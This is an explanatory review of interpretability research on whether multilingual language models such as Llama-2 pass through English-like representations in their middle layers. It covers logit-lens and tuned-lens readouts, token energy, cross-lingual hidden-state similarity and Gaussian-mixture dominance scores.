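# English-like pivot representations in the middle layers of multilingual language models

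## How a multilingual model processes text, and what working through English could mean

A multilingual language model is a neural network that continues text in many languages using one set of parameters. Most such models are trained on text that is mainly in one language, usually English. For example, the training corpus of Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, is 89.70% English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese. That 0.13% still comes to 2.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Llama-2 can work in Chinese, though it is less clear how it manages this with so little Chinese training text. A natural guess is that the model converts its input into English, works out the answer in English, and translates it back. Users already prompt models to translate questions into English first, because this often improves the answers. A language used as a go-between like this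 is called a pivot.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues tested the guess on Llama-2 and found that they could read English words out of the model's middle layers even when neither the question nor the answer was in English. Researchers still disagree about what that means. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) describes the evidence for language-neutral representations as mixed. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026), Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut found that different ways of measuring a model's internal language give different answers for the same model. The question is hard partly because "working in English" can mean several things once the text has become numbers.

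### From tokens to a prediction

These models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer first splits its input into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which in Llama-2 has 32,000 entries. The vocabulary covers some languages better than others. Of the words Wendler and colleagues used in their experiments, all the English words were single tokens, compared with only 55% of the French words and 13% of the Russian words.

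The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 in the largest. From here on it handles no words at all, only one vector per token position, which it passes through a stack of layers (32 in the smallest model, 80 in the largest). The vector at one position after a given layer is the *hidden state*. A layer does not replace the hidden state. It computes an update and adds it:

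$$x_{j,i} = x_{j-1,\,i} + u_j(x_{j-1,\,1},\; x_{j-1,\,2},\; \dots,\; x_{j-1,\,i})$$

Here $x_{j,i}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $j$, and $u_j$ is the layer's computation. Within it, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The list in brackets stops at $i$, so a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions.

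As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the hidden state is a running sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added since, so what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it. They also found that the vectors for input and output tokens mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions. The hidden state therefore has plenty of room for content that is not a word in any language.

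After the last layer comes the *unembedding*, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies each number in the hidden state by the corresponding number in the token's row and adds up the products. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. For example, if there were only three tokens, scores of 3, 1 and 0 would become probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. Any part of the hidden state at right angles to all the rows adds nothing to any score, but if it appears before the last layer, later layers can still use it and so affect the scores indirectly.

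### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Much of the evidence comes as amounts of uncertainty, and the usual measure is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because its outcome is easier to predict. A model that gave all 32,000 tokens the same probability would have an entropy of just under 15 bits, and one that gave a single token all the probability would have an entropy of zero. Bayazit and colleagues apply the same formula to languages instead of tokens, to measure whether a probe assigns a hidden state mostly to one language or spreads the probability over many.

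Conditional entropy, written $H(Y \mid X)$, is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. Suppose a friend reports how a fair coin landed. If the friend is always right, 0 bits of uncertainty remain. If the friend is wrong one time in ten, 0.47 bits remain, and if the friend looked at a different coin, the full 1 bit remains.

The measure can differ by direction. Chinese has separate everyday words for an elder brother (哥哥) and a younger one (弟弟). If both are equally common and the rest of the text gives no clue, the English word "brother" leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about which Chinese word it stands for, while either Chinese word leaves no uncertainty about "brother".

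### One prompt, from French to Chinese

One of Wendler and colleagues' prompts lists four French words, each followed by its Chinese translation: "vertu" with 德, "siège" with 座, "neige" with 雪, and "montagne" with 山. It ends with "fleur", the label for Chinese, and an opening quotation mark. The correct next token is 花 ("flower"). The prompt contains no English, so any English that appears inside the model comes from the model's own processing.

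The early layers assemble tokens into words and give each word a meaning that fits its context. The prediction has to come from the last position, which holds the quotation mark, so attention must carry there the information that the concept is a flower and that the answer should be in Chinese. The last few layers turn the hidden state at that position into one that scores highly against the row for 花. The *middle layers* are the ones between the early layers and the last few.

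If there is an English step, it should happen here, in one of two places. The hidden state over "fleur" could come to encode "flower" before attention moves any information from it, or the state over the quotation mark could encode "flower" before it encodes 花. The model picks a word only after the last layer, so the claim that there is an English step has to be a claim about vectors. It could mean that a hidden state yields an English word when someone applies the unembedding to it early (a method called the *logit lens*), or that the state is in the region of the space where the states for English text usually are. Bayazit and colleagues point out that a state can do one without the other.

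### Three hypotheses

The *lexical pivot* hypothesis is that the model literally converts its input into English words internally and works from those. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, come closest to this view. They propose that a model converts a query into English, reasons in English in the intermediate layers, and returns to the original language at the end. But they also think the feed-forward networks draw on knowledge in several languages during this process, so their version does not rely purely on English.

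A weaker claim, the *English-anchored shared space*, is that all languages share one concept space, but that space is closer to English output tokens than to those of other languages. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, split this claim into two conditions that can be tested separately. First, a sentence's hidden states should be more similar to those of its translation than to those of an unrelated sentence. Second, the hidden state for a Chinese text should be closer to the English token that would continue it than to the Chinese token. In their example, a Chinese sentence begins "This paper is so hard to", and its hidden state in the middle layers should be closer to "write" than to 写. Wendler and colleagues favour this reading of their results, and call English a pivot in a "semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

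A hidden state can decode as English without containing an English word, as a toy calculation in the spirit of their paper shows with invented numbers. Every vector has two entries, one for how strongly it expresses "flower" and one for language, with Chinese positive and English negative. The unembedding row for "flower" is (2, −1) and the row for 花 is (1, 1). The English row has the larger concept entry, as one might expect after so much English training. A hidden state of (3, 0) expresses the concept but neither language. It scores 6 against "flower" and 3 against 花, and a softmax over the two gives English 95%. If the final layers add 4 to the language entry, the scores become 2 and 7, and Chinese gets 99%. The decoded word changes from "flower" to 花, although the model never translated an English word.

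Under the third hypothesis, the *language-neutral space*, the shared concept space favours no language. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes something like this in the company's own model, Claude. When asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages, Claude activates the same core features (internal units that respond to one recognisable kind of content) for smallness and oppositeness. These features trigger a concept of largeness, which the model then expresses in the language of the question. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple form such a space could take. The hidden state for a word would be the sum of a concept part and a language part, at right angles to each other, so that either could change without affecting the other.

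The model may also share nothing between languages and have something like a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" running side by side, as Anthropic puts it. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) includes a version of this among its candidates, a space that depends on the input language. This possibility is mainly useful as a baseline, because it predicts that moving hidden states between languages should fail.

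The predictions of the three main hypotheses follow fairly directly from their definitions:

| | Lexical pivot | English-anchored shared space | Language-neutral space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding hidden states from the middle layers | English words, whatever the input and output | English words rank first, but much of the vector matches no word | No language consistently ranks first |
| Swapping hidden states between languages | Works once each input has become English; English sources do at least as well as others | Works between all languages, with an edge for English sources | Works equally well between all languages |
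| A distinction with no English word | Disappears, or survives as an English paraphrase | Survives outside the part that decodes as English, perhaps less sharply | Survives as well as any other distinction |

Decoding does little to distinguish the first two columns, as the toy calculation shows, and it is not a clean test of the third either. The lean towards English came from the rows used to decode the hidden state (3, 0), whose language entry did not lean towards English. Whether to call such a space neutral or anchored depends on whether its position relative to the output tokens counts as part of the space.

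Swaps are more informative, but they also need careful interpretation. Dumas and colleagues reason that if a model represents concept and language separately, the average of a concept's hidden states over several languages should still be usable, whereas if the two are entangled, it should not be. This is a good test against separate spaces for each language but a much weaker one against the lexical pivot. If a model had already turned five different inputs into English "flower", their hidden states would be nearly identical, so the average would easily remain usable. Asymmetry between languages can distinguish a neutral space from an anchored one. Schut and colleagues argue that in a universal space, vectors for steering a model towards a topic should work about equally well whichever language they come from.

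The hypotheses differ most in the last row of the table. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, define a lexical gap as a concept with no single-word equivalent in the target language, even if a phrase can express it. German "Schadenfreude" and Japanese "komorebi" (sunlight filtering through trees) are well-known gaps in English. Everyday kinship terms can also be gaps. Chinese and Japanese both have different words for elder and younger brothers, so translating 哥哥 (elder brother) into Japanese should be straightforward. But if only the English word "brother" passed through the middle layers, the model would have to guess which Japanese word to use. Jung and colleagues cite earlier work in which machine translation systems made larger errors of meaning on sentences with such kinship terms, across five target languages. Using an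 English word internally would cause the same sort of loss even when neither the source nor the target language is English.

Their own experiment addresses this only indirectly. They took vectors for emotion adjectives from models trained on Korean and English, and measured how similar each word's vector was to its nearest neighbour in the other language. Words with no translation (gap words) had weaker matches in 94% of the 4,000 variants tested from Korean to English, and in 97% from English to Korean. A classifier built on these similarities identified 18 of the 19 Korean gap words and 26 of the 27 English ones, but also produced a fair number of false alarms. So these models do not simply treat a gap word as equivalent to its closest match in the other language. But the vectors came from the first layer and the last few layers (plus one set of whole-sentence vectors), and a pivot would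 distort meaning in the middle layers. Dumas and colleagues, who did intervene in the middle layers, used only simple concepts, and list "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature) as the kind of word they did not study.

### Why the answer matters

If a model works through English, English ways of expressing meaning could influence how it handles other languages. Wendler and colleagues list vocabulary, grammar and metaphor among the things that could be affected, along with less visible ones such as emotional tone and reasoning about time. For example, speakers of Aymara, an Andean language, talk about the future as lying behind them. A model that handled Aymara through English concepts might get every word right and still reason about a future that lies ahead. Jung and colleagues cite work in which English-centred models struggled to respond appropriately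 to situations involving Korean emotion words that English lacks. That result does not establish that the models use English as an internal pivot, since a model that had seen too little Korean would also struggle. A representation space shared across languages would not necessarily prevent the problem either. Dumas and colleagues suggest that Western cultural biases may spread through such a space, though it also makes what a model learns in one language available in the others.

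The answer also bears on whether a model's languages share concepts. A concept is shared in the strict sense, which Wentworth and Lorell (2025) call redundancy in *Natural Latents*, only if each language alone is enough to recover it. If a meaning can be recovered from French text only with help from English, the two languages do not share it in this sense, no matter how well the model translates between them.

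## English words read out of the middle layers

### The logit lens

The logit lens works because the hidden states after every layer are vectors of the same length, so the unembedding fits all of them. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 and named it after the logit, a token's score before the softmax. It needs no training and takes only a few steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt, and save the hidden state at one position after every layer.
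2. Take one of these states, say the one after layer 50 of 80, and apply the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard length.
3. Apply the unembedding and the softmax, just as the model does after its last layer, to get a probability for every token.
4. Note which token comes first, or how much probability goes to the tokens of interest, and repeat for the other layers.

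The result is roughly what the model would predict if layers 51 to 80 did not exist.

Training fits the unembedding only to states from the last layer, so it isn't obvious that the lens should give anything sensible at other layers. It usually turns early states into gibberish. Later states are often readable, presumably because each layer adds to a running sum, and anything in the sum that favours a particular token can show up before the last layer.

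The lens reads out a *next* token, so "flower" at the quotation mark that ends the "fleur" prompt is an early candidate for the answer, in the wrong language. It is not a translation of the word at that position, because there is no word there. Wendler and colleagues got "flower" from the middle layers of the smallest Llama-2 on this prompt, and 花 after the last layer. To find out whether this happens regularly, they needed many prompts and a way to assign tokens to languages.

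### Prompts with one-word answers

Assigning tokens to languages is hard because some tokens are common in several languages. For example, "an" is common in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues avoided this problem by writing prompts where the right answer is a single, obvious word that belongs to one language, and looking only for that word and its English equivalent.

They used three tasks. The translation prompts all look like the "fleur" example. In the repetition task, each line has the same Chinese word twice, so the model only has to copy the last word. In the cloze task, the model fills in a missing word in a sentence. After two solved examples, it might see a sentence about something that people often give as a gift and grows in gardens, where the answer is "flower". GPT-4 wrote these sentences in English, and DeepL translated them into the other languages.

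The cleanest case was Chinese, which has many single-token words and doesn't put spaces between words. The researchers found 139 single-token Chinese words in Llama-2's vocabulary, mostly nouns, that also have a single-token English translation. They then translated the list into German, French and Russian and removed any word that starts with the same token as its English equivalent, such as French "photographier", which shares "photo" with "photograph". That left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

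Many of these words take more than one token, and even a one-token word can sometimes be spelled out in smaller pieces. So the probability of a language is the total probability of all tokens that could start the right word in that language:

$$P(\text{lang} = \ell) = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{Start}(w_\ell)} P(x_{n+1} = t \mid h_n^{(j)})$$

Here $w_\ell$ is the right answer in language $\ell$, $\text{Start}(w_\ell)$ is the set of tokens that could begin it, and $h_n^{(j)}$ is the hidden state at the last position after layer $j$. For "flower", the set includes "f", "fl", "flow" and "flower", each with and without a leading space. For 花, it includes the character's own token and the token for the first byte of its encoding.

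Suppose after some layer the lens gives 60% to "flower", 5% to "fl", 3% to "f" and 11% to 花. Then English has a probability of 68% and Chinese 11%. The remaining 21% is spread over other tokens, so the probabilities for the two languages don't have to add up to 100%. Counting prefixes overstates the probability of every language a bit, because a prefix like "f" could also be the start of another word, such as "fish".

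### Three phases in Llama-2

For their main translation result, Wendler and colleagues pooled 353 prompts for translating a German, French or Russian word into Chinese. In the first half of the layers, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English equivalent has any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rises sharply and then declines. The probability of the Chinese word grows slowly, overtakes that of the English word, and spikes in the last five layers. This pattern holds for the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and also for the cloze prompts.

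Words from the source language never appear in the lens output. When the model translates from German to Chinese, the probability of the German word stays at zero in every layer, even though the prompt is full of German and contains no English, so the lens is not simply showing the languages in the context.

In the largest model, the researchers divided the 80 layers into three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the lens output | Language ahead | What the layers do, in the view of Wendler and colleagues |
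|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | Neither | Combine tokens into words and larger units of meaning |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English | Represent the concept that the answer should express |
| 71–80 | Still low | Chinese | Turn the concept into a word in the target language |

An entropy of 14 bits corresponds to a choice among about 16,000 equally likely tokens, half of Llama-2's vocabulary, so the lens shows almost nothing in the first phase. An entropy of 1 to 2 bits corresponds to a choice among two to four tokens. Entropy drops at the same point in the model where English rises, so by then the hidden state already identifies the right concept, and the lens gives most of the probability to a few tokens.

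Wendler and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map that places each hidden state close to the tokens to which the lens assigns high probability. The English words formed one cluster and the Chinese words another. For German-to-Chinese translation prompts, the hidden state passed through the English cluster before reaching the Chinese one in later layers. This suggests that a state in the second phase makes English words in general more likely, as well as the correct one. The map isn't independent evidence of a detour, though, because its distances also come from the lens.

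Wendler and colleagues think Llama-2 probably doesn't translate into English and then work from the translation. Most of a middle-layer state points in directions that have little effect on the lens output, and they suggest that these directions carry other information, such as the context and the target language. They conclude that the model's internal common language is "not English but concepts", with a bias towards English. The curves alone can't confirm this, since the middle layers would also decode as English if the model were pivoting through English words.

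### Why copying a word shows less English

The English phase is weaker in the repetition task. For most languages, English still rises first, but the input language follows sooner than in the other tasks. The correct Chinese word rises together with English or even faster.

The English phase is a little surprising in the copying task, where the model only has to repeat a word. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model may have to process the prompt's meaning in the concept space before it can identify the task as copying. They point to tokenization to explain why Chinese differs from the other languages. The Chinese words in the experiment are all single tokens, whereas the tokenizer splits many of the French, German and Russian ones. When a language has its own token for a word, the model may rely less on the English-leaning concept.

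Their own check on Estonian doesn't fit this account well. Only one of the 99 Estonian words is a single token, so the tokenization account predicts a strong English phase. Yet in the repetition task Estonian behaved most like Chinese, and was already ahead of English in the middle layers. Copying the first fragment of a word may be easy whether or not the fragment is a whole word. Bayazit and colleagues, who repeated the tasks on three models, also found that the language of the prompt stands out more clearly in copying than in cloze prompts. They suggest this is because the word is already in the context when copying, while a cloze prompt requires the model to find a concept and then a word for it. That seems a simpler explanation for the weak English phase, though it doesn't explain why Chinese and Estonian differ from French, German and Russian.

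On translation, Estonian followed the usual pattern, with English in the middle layers and Estonian at the end, although the model got fewer answers right. The cloze task was too hard for the model. After the last layer, the right Estonian word had a probability of 0%, slightly lower than in the middle layers, where the lens gave English. Mistral-7B, a model from a different company, gave the same results as Llama-2 on the Chinese tasks.

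### From single words to ordinary text

All these prompts are lists of short, artificial examples, and the answer is always one word from a fixed list, so the English phase could be specific to such prompts. Wu and colleagues therefore ran three experiments on ordinary text, one without the lens and two with it.

In the first, they ran 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations through a model. They compared the hidden states at the last token of each sentence using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The raw similarities were high, but hidden states can be similar for reasons unrelated to meaning. So in each layer the researchers subtracted the average similarity between sentences that are *not* translations of each other. For example, if two translations score 0.8 and unrelated sentences score 0.7,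 only the difference of 0.1 is evidence of shared meaning.

Translations were more similar to each other than unrelated sentences were, most of all in the middle layers. This was true of Llama-2, Llama-3, the mainly Chinese model Baichuan-2, and BLOOM, which has no dominant language. So the middle layers seem to bring together sentences with the same meaning, and a model doesn't need a dominant language to do so. The experiment can't show whether English has a special position in the shared space, because the similarity between an English and a Chinese sentence is the same in both directions.

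Wu and colleagues used the logit lens on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3. They gave it the beginnings of 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia, with no solved examples or translation task. They then compared the probability of the Chinese token that actually came next with the probability of its English translation (or the first token of the translation, if it had several). In the early layers, neither probability was above chance. From layer 17 the English token was much more probable, and it stayed ahead until layer 31. The Chinese token became the more probable only at the very end of the model's 32 layers.

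Their third experiment dropped the list of right answers altogether. The researchers counted how often each token occurs in a large collection of text in each language, and used Bayes' rule to work out how strongly a token points to each language. For example, if a token makes up 0.1% of English text and 0.001% of Chinese text, and these are the only two languages, it counts as 99% English. They then averaged over everything the lens put out:

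$$p(z \mid h) \propto \sum_{w} p(z \mid w)\; p_{\text{lens}}(w \mid h)$$

where $z$ is a language, $w$ a token and $h$ a hidden state. The calculation treats all languages as equally likely beforehand. A prior that matched the training data would have favoured English even more. On 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, the Llama models again gave mainly English in the intermediate layers when they read Chinese, and Chinese only in the final layers. The models with 70 billion parameters behaved much like the smaller ones. This measure picks up English tokens of any kind, relevant or not, so it is less specific than the comparison of right answers. But it does show that the lean towards English isn't confined to a few well-chosen nouns.

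English words also appear in the middle layers when the prompt is arithmetic. Wu and colleagues also gave Llama-3 unfinished sums such as "8=5+" and compared the probabilities of the numeral "3" and the word "three". The two were similar until about layer 25, when the numeral became dominant. The model hardly needs an English number word to get from one numeral to another. It seems more likely that the hidden state represents the quantity and is close to both the numeral and the word.

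### Content words and function words

Some words carry much more of a sentence's meaning than others. Schut and colleagues tested whether this affects how much English appears in the middle layers. They used four models: Aya-23-35B (trained on 23 languages), Llama-3.1-70B (eight languages), Mixtral-8x22B (five) and Gemma-2-27B (officially only English). Each model wrote 720 sentences from short openings in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin.

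In one example, given the French for "The boat sailed smoothly on the", Llama-3.1 continued with a phrase about the calm water of the lake and then a sentence about the sun. In the middle layers, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". It showed no English equivalents before "du" ("of the") or "le" ("the"). With a Dutch opening that means "They grow their own", the lens showed the English word "growing" several tokens before the model wrote the Dutch verb "kweken", which may mean that the model had already begun to prepare the verb.

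To measure this on a larger scale, Schut and colleagues collected the English words that the lens gave for each word a model generated. They asked GPT-4o to pick the closest match and rate it from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (exact translation). They counted a word as having passed through English if the rating was 4 or more. By this measure, 71% of the Mandarin words in Gemma's sentences passed through English, 69% in Mixtral's, 55% in Llama's and 41% in Aya's.

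Nouns and verbs often had an English stage in all four models, but prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely did in Aya and Llama. Schut and colleagues' explanation is that nouns and verbs determine what a sentence means, and the models choose them in a space close to English. That would make sense if the middle layers determine the meaning and the later ones handle the grammar of a particular language. Choosing between French "le" and "la", for instance, requires the noun's gender, which English doesn't mark.

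The method may also exaggerate the difference. A noun like "lac" has an obvious English equivalent, but "du" corresponds to two English words, and the translation of many prepositions depends on context. A judge looking for a single matching word will therefore find fewer matches for function words, even if the model treats them no differently. But the judge could also be lenient, since one worked example in its instructions rates "how" as a close synonym of Dutch "waarop" ("on which"). The ratings are probably fine for comparing models, because the researchers checked 100 of them by hand, but I wouldn't read much into the exact percentages.

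Words spelled the same in English and the language the model is writing are a separate problem. If the lens gives "water" while the model is writing Dutch, the word could be English or Dutch. Of the words that Schut and colleagues used to build their prompts, 14 are identical in English and Dutch, and about as many in English and French. They marked these words separately in their results instead of counting them as clear cases of English. Mandarin shares no spellings with English, yet its rates of English words are still high, so shared spellings can't be the main reason for the English stage. Wendler and colleagues removed words that share a first token with English, but Bayazit and colleagues kept them. As a result, Bayazit and colleagues' findings for Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Russian are less ambiguous than those for French.

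The four models differ a lot in how much English they show. Schut and colleagues suggest that this could be due to how multilingual the training was or to model size, with smaller models having less room for separate representations. Size doesn't explain the order very well, because Aya has half as many parameters as Llama-3.1 and showed the least English of all.

### Tests on newer models

The closest replication comes from Bayazit and colleagues, who ran copying, cloze and translation prompts on Llama-2-7B, Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B, a more recent and more multilingual model. Their translation test was much larger than the original, with 16,146 prompts in nine non-English languages. They also computed a probability for the answer in every candidate language, so the test could have detected a third language in the middle layers. In Llama-2, English kept a relatively high probability across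 layers, which supports the original result. English was weaker in Aya and weaker still in Apertus, where the target language overtook it at an earlier layer.

The English phase also seems to persist during training. *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on building a language model for Southeast Asia, ran the Chinese cloze task on successive training checkpoints of two 7-billion-parameter models. Below layer 20, neither Chinese nor English had a meaningful probability. Around layer 24, English was clearly more probable than Chinese across checkpoints, and in deeper layers the probability shifted towards Chinese.

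Evidence from longer answers is harder to interpret. In *LinguaMap*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) gave exam questions in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese to two sizes of Qwen-3. At each layer, they decoded the most likely token for every position in the answer, joined the tokens into words, and used a language identifier to classify the words. In the 32-billion-parameter model, English dominated until layer 55, after which the target language became more common. In the 8-billion-parameter model, English dominated most layers, and French was the only target language to partly recover near the end.

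This English phase looks even stronger than the one in Llama-2, but Qwen-3-32B often failed to answer in the right language. When the whole prompt was in one language, only 45% of its answers to these exam questions were in that language, averaged across languages including English. If a model is about to answer a Hindi question in English, English words in its middle layers are an early version of its output. Evidence of a detour through English would have to come only from the answers that were in Hindi. Tasks with one-word answers have less of this problem, because the target word overtakes English by the last layer.

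English in the prompt causes a similar difficulty. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the lens to the first token of a model's written reasoning, and compared Qwen-3 with two models adapted to Japanese, Swallow and CAT-Thinking. On science questions in English, Qwen-3 shifted to English tokens at an earlier layer than the other two, but this is not a sign of a pivot because the prompt was already in English. Despite the English questions, Qwen-3 and Swallow also produced many Chinese tokens, while CAT-Thinking produced mostly Japanese ones from the early layers on. The paper treats the lens as suggestive, not as causal evidence.

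In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used the lens on Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model, as it was about to translate English sentences. They added up the probabilities of function words that exist only in English. When the target was Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, this total was 1.2% at layer 16, peaked at 47% at layer 22 and fell to 3% by layer 33. When the target was Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed at 5–10% up to layer 23, then jumped to 38% at layer 24 and reached 97% by layer 33.

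The 47% is compatible with the finding that function words rarely pass through English, because the two measurements differ in several ways. Qian and Scherrer looked only at the position just before the translation begins, where an English sentence could easily start with "the", and the text to be translated was in English. Schut and colleagues looked at every word of sentences that continued a non-English opening, and checked whether each function word's own equivalent appeared. A model can favour "the" before the output language is determined, and still write "du" in the middle of a French sentence without passing through English.

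## What the readout method adds to the English result

The logit lens turns a hidden state into words with the unembedding, so its output depends on both. Some of the English in its middle-layer output could therefore come from the rows of the unembedding, even if the hidden states don't favor any language. Researchers have tried to find out how much does by working out what the lens misses and by reading the same hidden states with other methods.

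### How a neutral state can read as English

The toy example from the first section, with rows (2, −1) for "flower" and (1, 1) for 花, shows how strong this effect can be. A hidden state with concept entry $c$ and language entry $l$ (positive for Chinese) scores $2c - l$ against "flower" and $c + l$ against 花. The difference is $c - 2l$, so "flower" scores higher whenever $l$ is less than half of $c$.

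| Hidden state | Score for "flower" | Score for 花 | English share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| (3, 0) | 6 | 3 | 95% |
| (5, 0) | 10 | 5 | 99% |
| (3, 1) | 5 | 4 | 73% |
| (3, 2) | 4 | 5 | 27% |

The lens decodes the first three states as English, although they are neutral. The state (3, 1) leans towards Chinese, but the lens still gives English 73%. The English probability also rises as the concept entry grows. A model that became more certain that the answer was a flower, without doing anything about language, would therefore appear to be moving into English. In Llama-2, the English probability rises at the same layers where the entropy drops, which is consistent with this explanation.

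The whole effect comes from giving the English row a larger concept entry. If the two rows had equal concept entries, a neutral state would favor neither language. Wendler and colleagues also assume a larger English entry in their sketch of the model, but they did not measure it. So the example shows only that a neutral state *could* produce the English phase.

### What the logit lens leaves out

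Suppose the hidden state has a third entry, which records the language the answer should be in, and both rows have a zero there. The state (3, 0, 16) gets the same two scores as (3, 0). The final normalisation would shrink both scores without changing which is higher. The lens therefore still puts English first, although the state already specifies that the answer should be Chinese. The last layers can use the third entry to raise the language entry, and the lens switches to Chinese only after they do.

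To find out how much of a real hidden state the lens can use, Wendler and colleagues defined a quantity called *token energy*:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\,\lVert \hat{U}h \rVert^2 \,/\, \lVert h \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{v^2}\,\lVert \hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top} \rVert_F^2}$$

Here $v$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $\hat{U}$ is the unembedding with every row scaled to length 1. The numerator is the average squared cosine similarity between the hidden state and the token rows, and the denominator is the same average among the token rows themselves. A state that pointed the same way as a typical token row would therefore have a token energy of about 100%. In the toy example, the token energy is 109% for (3, 0) and 20% for (3, 0, 16).

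In the largest Llama-2, token energy on translation prompts is also around 20% until layer 70, then rises to 30% over the last ten layers, just as the lens output changes from English to Chinese. The lens decodes English words from about layer 41, but token energy hardly changes at that point. If the model wrote an English word into the hidden state in the same way it later writes a Chinese one, token energy should rise both times. The lack of an earlier rise is some evidence against the simplest form of the lexical pivot, but it does not exclude English words in some other format, such as the model's input embeddings.

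Wendler and colleagues suggest that, besides the context and the target language, the rest of the hidden state may hold intermediate results that attention or later layers need. All of this can affect the lens's scores, because the token rows in Llama-2 span all 8,192 dimensions. But the top quarter of the principal components (the directions in which the rows vary most) accounts for half of the rows' variance, so content in many of the other directions has little effect.

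The lens also has problems unrelated to language. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the updates from the skipped layers may be far from zero even on average, and that different layers can represent the same content differently.

Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability the lens gave each token over a large amount of text, and compared the result with the same average for the model's final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family differed by only 0.0068 bits. On the multilingual model BLOOM, the lens often returned the input token in more than half of the layers. So the lens systematically favours some tokens over others. They did not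 break this bias down by language, so their figures do not show whether it favours English.

### Why the tuned lens errs the other way

The remedy that Belrose and colleagues propose is the *tuned lens*, which applies a trained correction to the hidden state before the logit lens:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

The tuned lens gives each layer $\ell$ its own matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$. The matrix converts that layer's representations into the form the last layer uses, and the vector makes up for the average effect of the remaining layers. Training adjusts both to match the lens output to the model's final output as closely as possible, while the model stays fixed. The tuned lens has much lower bias than the logit lens and makes more accurate predictions.

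The tuned lens's training target is a problem when testing for an English stage. When the model answers in Chinese, its final output is Chinese, so training pushes the lens's correction to produce Chinese from every layer. Wendler and colleagues decided against the tuned lens because it would "optimize away" the signal they were looking for.

In the toy example, suppose the last layers always add a quarter of the third entry to the language entry. The best correction would do the same, turning (3, 0, 16) into (3, 4, 16), which scores 2 against "flower" and 7 against 花. Chinese would then get 99%, whereas the logit lens gave English 95% on the same hidden state. The correction uses information that is in the state, but it also does a step that the model has not done yet. If the state held an actual English word together with a signal to answer in Chinese, the correction could learn to translate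 the word, and the readout would no longer show the English stage.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows this problem in practice by comparing several lenses on prompts where Claude has to work out an unspoken intermediate step. The tuned lens tended to miss the step and go straight to the answer. Finding no English with a tuned lens is therefore only weak evidence against an English stage, and finding English with a logit lens is also only weak evidence for one.

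### Comparing hidden states without decoding words

Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, avoid the unembedding altogether. They ask which language's hidden states a given state most resembles. They tested two multilingual models with 24 layers each, mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) and BLOOM (1.7 billion), in four steps:

1. Run the same 100 sentences through the model in nine languages, and average the hidden states of the tokens that make up each word.
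2. At each layer, pool the words from all nine languages and keep only the principal components that together account for 98% of the variance.
3. Describe each language's words by a Gaussian, a cloud with a centre $\mu$ and a spread $\Sigma$. Together the nine clouds form a *Gaussian mixture model*.
4. Use Bayes' rule to work out how likely it is that each word's state came from each cloud, with all languages equally likely beforehand.

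For a language $T$ and a hidden state $h$, the last step gives

$$P(T \mid h) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_T, \Sigma_T)}{\sum_{L} \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_L, \Sigma_L)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the density of the cloud at $h$. The *dominance score* of $T$ is the average of this probability over words from all the other languages. If a model worked in English, French and Hindi words should end up in the English cloud in the middle layers, and English should score far above the rest.

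In the layers where the languages overlapped most (3 to 14 in mGPT and 5 to 18 in BLOOM), English scored about 0.10, much like the others. Hindi scored highest, reaching 0.20 in mGPT. Shani and Basirat conclude that the middle layers form a shared space that no single language dominates.

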